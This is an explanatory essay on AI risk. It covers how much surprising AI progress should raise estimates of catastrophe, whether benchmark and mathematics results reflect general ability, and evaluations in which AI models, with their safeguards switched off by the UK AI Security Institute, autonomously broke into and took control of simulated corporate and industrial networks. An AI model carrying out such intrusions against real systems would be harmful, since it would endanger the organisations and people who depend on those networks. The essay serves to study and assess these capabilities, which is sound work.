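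Christiano had agreed beforehand that this result would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". One bit means a likelihood ratio of 2, and Yudkowsky had given the result a 16% chance while Christiano had given it 8%. If no AI system had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

Suppose an observer gives Yudkowsky's general view of AI a 20% chance of being right and Christiano's an 80% chance, and that catastrophe is 90% likely on Yudkowsky's view and 20% likely on Christiano's. Her overall estimate of catastrophe is then 34%. One bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, which is a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise her confidence in that view to 33% and her estimate of catastrophe to about 43%.

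That would be a substantial increase, but the bet was a poor test of the two views. At the time, Christiano called it mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. It also didn't test whether trends continue, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. One reader thought a ratio of 2 was far too strong and suggested something like 1.05. Christiano basically agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice to observers. With a ratio of 1.05, the observer's estimated probability of catastrophe would rise by less than one percentage point.

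Others gave gold a higher probability than Yudkowsky did. One reader of the post gave it 30%. Another had just bet against it on a play-money market, pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, because he thought the market was much too optimistic. A third believed that most people working in deep learning would give it more than 16%. If the third reader was right, people who simply thought AI research was going well predicted the result better than Yudkowsky, the best-known theorist of AI catastrophe, and the gold medal supports their view at least as much as his.

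Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem also turned out well. The gold-level systems of 2025 solved five of the six problems and failed on the sixth, which counted as the hardest under his rules. He had said in advance that he would change his mind less if AI won gold but couldn't solve the hardest problems.

He had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's power, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both changes concern when powerful AI arrives and how abruptly. He did not list any direct change in how likely it is to be hostile, so for him the medal would have mattered mainly because it suggested there was less time to prepare.

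A theory should lose credit when its predictions fail, and people who worried about AI early on did not foresee some important things about language models. Much of their discussion was about machines that would follow an instruction literally, with disastrous results. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience, treated giving a machine human values as a hard and unsolved problem. Few expected the leading AI systems to learn from human writing, and to understand casual requests and discuss ethics fluently well before they could outthink their makers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on AI risk for years, writes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that some part of him had never imagined that people could just talk to a smart enough AI system and it would understand them.

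Defenders of the early theory reply that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. Bostrom made this point in his book, so they didn't invent it afterwards as an excuse. But if the theory is equally compatible with machines that understand us and machines that don't, it made no prediction about language models on this point and gets no support from them.

The early worriers did get some things right. Carlsmith mentions that they had warned of companies racing one another, and that in early 2023 the head of Microsoft announced that "the race starts today". He also notes that the public's sympathy for concerns about AI surprised some pessimists and made them slightly more hopeful. He objects to counting empirical evidence only when it raises concern. He recalls a worried researcher saying he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only arguments from pure reasoning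 for comfort. That can't be right, because if seeing something would make a person more worried, failing to see it should make him at least a little less worried.

Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test because many of its distinctive predictions can't be checked until late. When he and Christiano looked for outcomes that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, they couldn't find any clear ones that would be settled before the catastrophe he predicts. One candidate was a company spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. His view could still be true, but surprises before the catastrophe can't do much to confirm it.

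### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith's essay describes a pattern he noticed in other people and then in himself. When a company releases a better AI model, many people who had not been worried about catastrophe try it and become much more worried. This makes sense if they had not expected such a good model. But anyone who expects AI to keep improving, and expects to find the improved systems frightening, should already be more worried.

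Bayes' rule implies that a consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant future model, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

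She can rationally predict that her estimate will probably go up. It has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, and these balance exactly. She goes wrong if she can't fully imagine the frightening model in advance. She might guess that it would raise her estimate to only 20%, which makes her estimate today 18%. Then the model arrives, as she expected, and her estimate jumps from 18% to 50%, which is more than the arrival of a model she had thought 80% likely can justify.

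This also limits how far anyone can expect their estimate to move. The chance that an estimate will grow to x times its present size should never be more than 1 in x. Someone at 1% should think it at most 50% likely that she will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%, because a 10% chance of being at 10% already accounts for her whole 1%. The limit is severe for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, which Thorstad later called too generous. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, who should think it unlikely that they will ever become much more hopeful.

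Carlsmith may have broken this rule himself. In 2021 he published a report that put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave the relevant kind of AI a 65% chance of arriving by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if it did arrive. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his estimate, although by his own rule he should have thought in 2021 that such an increase was less than 50% likely. He writes that he may have seen enough new evidence in the meantime to justify the change, or may just have been wrong before.

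Some people can reasonably expect their worry to grow for a while. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, you will pass a sign saying so after a mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is now 8%, and it will probably rise to 10% when you reach the one-mile point and find no sign. But if your estimate jumps to 50% there, you must also have changed your mind about how many waterfalls are deadly, and the missing sign is not evidence about that. Someone who thinks that AGI is likely to arrive, and that it will probably be safe, is in much the same position, and should become a bit more worried as AGI gets closer.

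Future fear may be a bad guide to present danger. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash likely once she is in her seat, but that gives her no reason to think it likely today. Carlsmith accepts this and calls it a matter of judgement when to trust a future reaction. He tends to trust his later self on AI because that self will have seen more. I think he is right if what he will have seen is experiments and measurements. He is less clearly right if it is an impressive machine, which can frighten people without teaching them anything new.

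The rule only requires a person's present estimate to agree with the ones she expects to hold later. If they don't agree, she can either become more worried now or decide that her later alarm would be an overreaction.

### People who had already counted the progress in

The same reasoning explains why some people barely react to news that alarms others. After METR's November report on Anthropic's faster progress, Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his expectations because, he wrote, "I had already made major ones." He thought people making major changes were probably wise to do so, but that needing to make them showed they had been mistaken earlier.

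For someone in Mowshowitz's position, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change his estimate of the danger. He is still among the more worried commentators, and his worry doesn't depend on being surprised. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a lack of surprise as reassurance, or to treat surprise as proof of danger.

Still, people who paid careful attention to the same trends could reach the opposite conclusion. A reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument that people made between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, which seemed impossible, so progress would soon have to stall. According to the reader, computing power was doubling every six to ten months instead, and models gained more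 from it than early estimates had implied.

Anyone who treats fast progress as evidence of danger should also be ready to lower their estimate when progress looks slower than they thought. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data later in November and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. That finding should have made people a little less worried if METR's report had raised their concern, or if they had already assumed that progress was doubling in speed across the industry.

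### Earlier technologies that beat expectations

The likelihood ratio also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is how often harmless technologies surprise people. The historical example that people worried about AI cite most is nuclear weapons, a surprise that did prove dangerous. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Less than twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

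Other technologies that beat expectations have varied in how dangerous they turned out to be. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War, but aircraft on their own have never threatened humanity's survival. The International Energy Agency's main scenarios underestimated the growth of solar power for years, and that growth led to cheap electricity. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, in 2003, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to around $1,000 by the late 2010s. Sequencing could help somebody design a dangerous virus, but so far it has mostly helped doctors and biologists.

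One of these four surprises led directly to a weapon that could destroy civilisation, but four hand-picked cases prove very little. For a more systematic study, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a team at AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends for sudden jumps. They found ten events that clearly added more progress than another century of the earlier trend would have brought. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles were two of them. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. But the other eight events were an Egyptian pyramid, an enormous steamship, a bridge in New York, two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a new superconductor and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World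 War that could shell Paris from 75 miles away but did little military damage.

So two of the ten greatly increased humanity's ability to destroy itself. This count is only a rough guide to surprise, because a sudden jump is not the same as a failed forecast. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted that missiles would suddenly become the fastest way to deliver a weapon across an ocean. AI has also often surprised forecasters without a sudden jump. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, showed no large jumps.

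The 20% and 25% figures don't establish the chance that a surprising technology will be catastrophic. They also don't give the likelihood ratio, which requires knowing how many dangerous and harmless technologies arrived without surprising anyone. Suppose history contained 5 dangerous technologies, 2 of them surprises, and 100 harmless ones, 30 of them surprises. Then 30 of the 32 surprises would be harmless, but surprise would still be slight evidence of danger. It would occur in 40% of dangerous technologies and 30% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

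Nobody has made such a count. In the AI Impacts study, 32% of the trends had at least one large jump. If 32% of harmless technologies produced a jump like that, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 3, even if every dangerous technology produced one. But the researchers chose many of their trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump, so the true share is probably lower, which would allow a higher ratio. With so little evidence, a ratio between 1 and 2 for surprise alone seems reasonable. That would raise a 10% estimate of danger to at most about 18%.

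In 15 of the trends Grace examined, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump may therefore signal more fast progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, surprises are a reason to expect further rapid progress, which would affect the estimate of danger mainly by leaving less time to prepare.

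The examples people remember are a biased sample, which makes it harder to judge how often surprising technologies are dangerous. People retell the story of Rutherford and Szilard because the bomb worked. They rarely mention the experts who underestimated solar panels, or the many times an eminent scientist dismissed an idea and was right. Someone who tries to recall surprising technologies will therefore think of too many dangerous ones. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because nobody would be left to record a technology that wiped out humanity. Our survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

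The physics of the chain reaction gave Szilard good reason to be afraid. His worry had little to do with surprise, although Rutherford's mistake made the story memorable. Szilard saw that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, and each of those struck another atom, the reaction could multiply and release an enormous amount of energy. He had this idea more than five years before anyone discovered that uranium could sustain such a reaction, and he tried to keep his patent on it secret because he understood what it could be used for.

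## Does success at tasks once reserved for humans show general ability?

An AI system that proves a famous theorem does no harm by proving it. The proof bears on whether the system is dangerous only if whatever made it good at mathematics also makes it good at something harmful, such as breaking into computers or designing a weapon. In that case, the proof gives reason to worry about abilities that nobody has tested yet.

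The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. So we can reasonably guess that a brilliant mathematician would pick up chemistry quickly, but the same kind of guess about a machine has been badly wrong before.

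### The lesson of chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It could not play draughts or discuss poetry. Hofstadter had assumed that a machine would need to play chess roughly as people do, by drawing on a broad understanding, but fast search was enough.

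Go has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach, and some people hoped it would be a better test. In 2016 AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind had trained on human games and then on games against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that it made no sense to ask AlphaGo to do anything other than play Go. Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one general learning method, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and each network could play only the game it was trained on.

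The roboticist Hans Moravec had explained in 1988 why such victories mislead people. He observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we do these very hard things without effort, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we find it difficult. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, still holds to some extent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

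How hard a task is for people is therefore weak evidence of what a machine needs in order to do it. This weakens the argument's first premise, that AI systems now do things people thought were reserved for humans, because people once thought the same about chess.

### One model, many tasks

Unlike Deep Blue, a single language model can write a program, translate a contract and prove a theorem. Developers trained early language models to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, and these models began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

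A model might have this breadth because one underlying ability helps with every task, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. Or it might have many separate abilities that all improve because developers work on each one. Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. The main evidence for telling them apart is how models' scores on different benchmarks correlate.

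AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 if models rank in exactly the same order on two benchmarks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

This agreement makes it possible to summarise a model in one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fitting a curve of this form:

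expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link them. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 40% on a hard one. If a third model scored 95% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one, it beat A and lost to B, so B is probably the strongest of the three even though its raw score is lower than A's.

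The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on a chart of the index is therefore weak evidence that ability is growing steadily.

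### What a common factor proves

Researchers use principal component analysis to find out how much a single number leaves out. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, or difference between models. In Epoch AI's data, this sum captured about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight, as we would expect if a general ability raised scores on all of them.

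The next component was barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI's analyst could not at first tell what it measured. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". Anthropic had focused on programming agents, and its models were not then exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on every task, that focus should have improved their mathematics just as much. The analyst took this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

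Other researchers found that one factor explained a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reported 79.4%. Krakauer got 90% from 19 models and five benchmarks. These figures are hard to compare because they depend so much on which tests and models a researcher includes. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, earlier researchers disagreed even about the number of factors. One team found three and another found one.

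Even a share of 90% would not prove that models have a single underlying ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates strongly with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, newer AI models have had more computing power, data and money behind them, so they beat older ones at nearly everything, whether or not their abilities are connected. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will tend to correlate for this reason.

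One remedy is to compare only models of about the same age. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The main factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when companies had begun training models to reason at length before answering. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

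The tests may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* found that its ten benchmarks all depended heavily on the common factor, and it interprets this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If ten exams all reward quick, accurate answers to well-defined questions, a model that is good at giving such answers will do well on all ten but could still be bad at running a shop. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because companies don't publish their training data.

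The evidence fits a mixture of the two worlds, with some ability shared across tasks and a good deal of separate work on each. To the extent that abilities are shared, a developer who trains a model to be better at mathematics also makes it better at hacking, even without meaning to. Developers could leave out harmful abilities that need separate work, but this is less reassuring because companies can afford to train models for anything that customers will pay for, and customers pay a great deal for programming, which is close to hacking.

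### Mathematics and puzzles in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent gains have come in mathematics. By the end of 2025, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and scored about 41% on the main part of FrontierMath. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's harder set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of all its problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43 in June 2026. These corrections can't plausibly explain such a large rise.

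ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a model can handle something new. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. In the spring of 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. It also reported a score of 99.9% that month with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

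The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. The 99.9% score may be more relevant to what somebody could do with Astra, because anyone who wants results will use the best software available. Either score counts against the view that language models only repeat what they have practised. The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, had argued that high scores on ordinary benchmarks show skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, rather than intelligence. His objection still has some force, because Astra's developers could have trained it on similar games, but less than when every model scored under 1%. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

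AI systems have also begun to solve problems that no human had solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and then withdrew the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of Erdős's problems had missed. But in May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled a fairly well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points.

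In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it, and they had been close to solving the problem themselves. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, relaying a BBC report, says that by December researchers still had less confidence in this proof than in the later proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

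On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 further papers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that one of the results would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the papers later had to be corrected or withdrawn.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

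The proof is almost certainly correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in it. A proof checker can only confirm that the code proves the statement it contains, so someone must also check that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. According to the communities' account, reproduced in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they took a version of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that version. They also ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

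Nobody yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge says that the code is "full of garbage" and could probably be much simpler, and one team has already compressed it to about 76,000 lines. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It has not awarded the prize, which its rules allow only after publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

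Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he wrote, and supplied key steps in areas where he was not yet an expert. The result is therefore evidence of what Claude can do with an expert directing it, which is also how a skilled attacker would use it.

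Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that, before the Riemann Hypothesis was proved, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year. It also quotes Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. The article itself is more cautious, suggesting that the intelligence such a proof requires may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding.

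That is possible because mathematics, like chess, has exact rules, and a computer can quickly check a finished proof. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work. A wedding plan can't be checked this way. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a language model that people also use to write software and summarise documents, and Alpöge could discuss the proof with it in English. Anthropic's models were comparatively weak at mathematics a year or two earlier. Either the company has since trained them heavily on mathematics or some of their programming ability carried over, but outsiders can't tell which.

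So a language model's success at mathematics is some evidence that it can do harmful things, whereas Deep Blue's success at chess was almost no evidence that it could. The evidence is strongest for tasks like hacking, which also consist of long chains of exact steps with a clear test of success. It is much weaker for tasks that depend on physical skill or on judging people.

### Uneven abilities

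Margondai and colleagues call AI's abilities a "jagged frontier". AI systems overtake experts on well-defined tasks, while people still lead in other areas, including reliability over long tasks, knowing when they are wrong, and learning from few examples. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on at least a thousand times as many. In Vending-Bench, a simple simulation of running a vending-machine business, every model tested in 2025 sometimes fell into a spiral of mistakes and did not recover.

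Such lists tend to go out of date. The same authors counted unfamiliar puzzles as a lasting human advantage, because the best systems had scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in 2025. Astra's results on that benchmark's successor have made the claim much harder to defend. The robots' 12% probably reflects a more lasting weakness, since it is harder for a model to practise housework millions of times than to practise algebra that often.

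The unevenness of AI systems' abilities is good evidence that they don't think as people do, but weaker evidence that they are safe. A system that can't fold laundry could still be the best hacker in the world. The danger depends on which things a system does well.

### Faulty and leaked tests

A high score can also come from a bad test. Many benchmark questions are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them, a problem called contamination. Researchers cited by Margondai and colleagues gave models only the description of a software bug and asked which file contained it. The models did far better on projects from SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, than on other projects, which suggests that they had memorized the SWE-bench projects. In MMLU, another benchmark, the answer key is wrong for about 6.5% of the questions.

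People had checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to fix such problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the benchmark as a measure of progress, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

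Contamination makes models look better than they are, and tests that reject good answers make them look worse. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but neither flaw could produce a rise from 5% to 98% on problems that the testers had kept private. Contamination is even less of a worry with open problems, provided that they really are open. GPT-5's ten "solutions" were to problems that had already been solved, but there was no published proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that a model could have memorized.

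### Passing tests and being useful

Software can pass every automatic test and still be unfit to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases. METR's reviewers read the code and judged none of it ready to merge, because of problems such as missing documentation, too few tests and untidy code. Judged by the benchmark score alone, more than a third of the work would have seemed finished.

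This is a serious problem for a company that has to maintain the software for years. It matters less for the question of danger, because the code's core functions were often correct and code used to break into a system doesn't need documentation. Newer models write much better code than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but that alone doesn't show that the gap between passing tests and producing finished work has closed.

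The gap appears outside programming too. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals in 44 occupations compared AI work with human work without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's work as equal or better in just under half of the tasks. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict and more useful as slowly as sceptics predict. But it also says his view is hard to reconcile with the revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew nearly fivefold in 2025. Customers don't usually pay that much more for a product that has only improved on tests, though some may have paid in the hope that it would become more useful.

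Reliability probably explains much of the gap. METR measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time. Margondai and colleagues report an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which that length falls to about a quarter if the system has to succeed 80% of the time. A system that completes two-hour tasks half the time would then complete only half-hour tasks 80% of the time.

How much this limits a system depends on the consequences of failure. A travel agency can't use a system that books the wrong flight one time in five. A mathematician can use one that fails a thousand times, because the proof checker Lean rejects the bad proofs and she needs only one good one. Somebody trying to break into a computer is often in a similar position, since most failed attempts set him back little and he knows at once when he is in. Growing a dangerous virus by trial and error is harder,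 because each failure uses up weeks and materials, and the person may not be able to tell what went wrong.

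## Have the unexpected gains reached abilities that can do great harm?

The unexpected gains have reached dangerous abilities in hacking. Leading AI systems can now break into well-protected computer networks without human help, at least in simulations, and they got there sooner than their testers expected. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. A model passed a difficult virology test at least five years before most experts thought one would, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, AI gave beginners little measurable help.

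These findings concern what AI systems can do, not what they tend to do unasked.

### Breaking into computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models, often before release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has studied more than 30 systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. In its simplest hacking tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single system. Real attacks usually link dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

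In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. It also succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tests on single systems. No model could complete any of these tests before April 2025.

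The following month, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to complete. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computer systems that control machinery in factories and power stations. Such an attack is more relevant to mass harm than one on office computers.

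Both ranges were easy targets in that the model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, which implies almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview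 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

The size of that last jump is unclear because the test had become almost too easy for the models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The February figure is more robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, so both groups found that progress had sped up.

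### A network with no planted weakness

AISI's next ranges were harder. AISI spent five months building one of them, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate route for the attacker to find.

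AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

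Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI, which ran the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The result is one of the few surprises about AI that directly concern a dangerous capability.

However, the models' test was easier than the one AISI had made its prediction about. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login details. This let them skip the outer machines they should have had to break into first. So AISI's prediction may have been less wrong than it seems. But the error probably doesn't explain why the new models did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same head start.

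Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic security software, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Zero Energy was small and kept everything on its own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services.

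Real networks can be easier to attack than Zero Energy, though, because many contain old machines that nobody maintains. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

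AISI considers its result a minimum. A larger budget, better software around the model, or a human expert guiding it could improve performance. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

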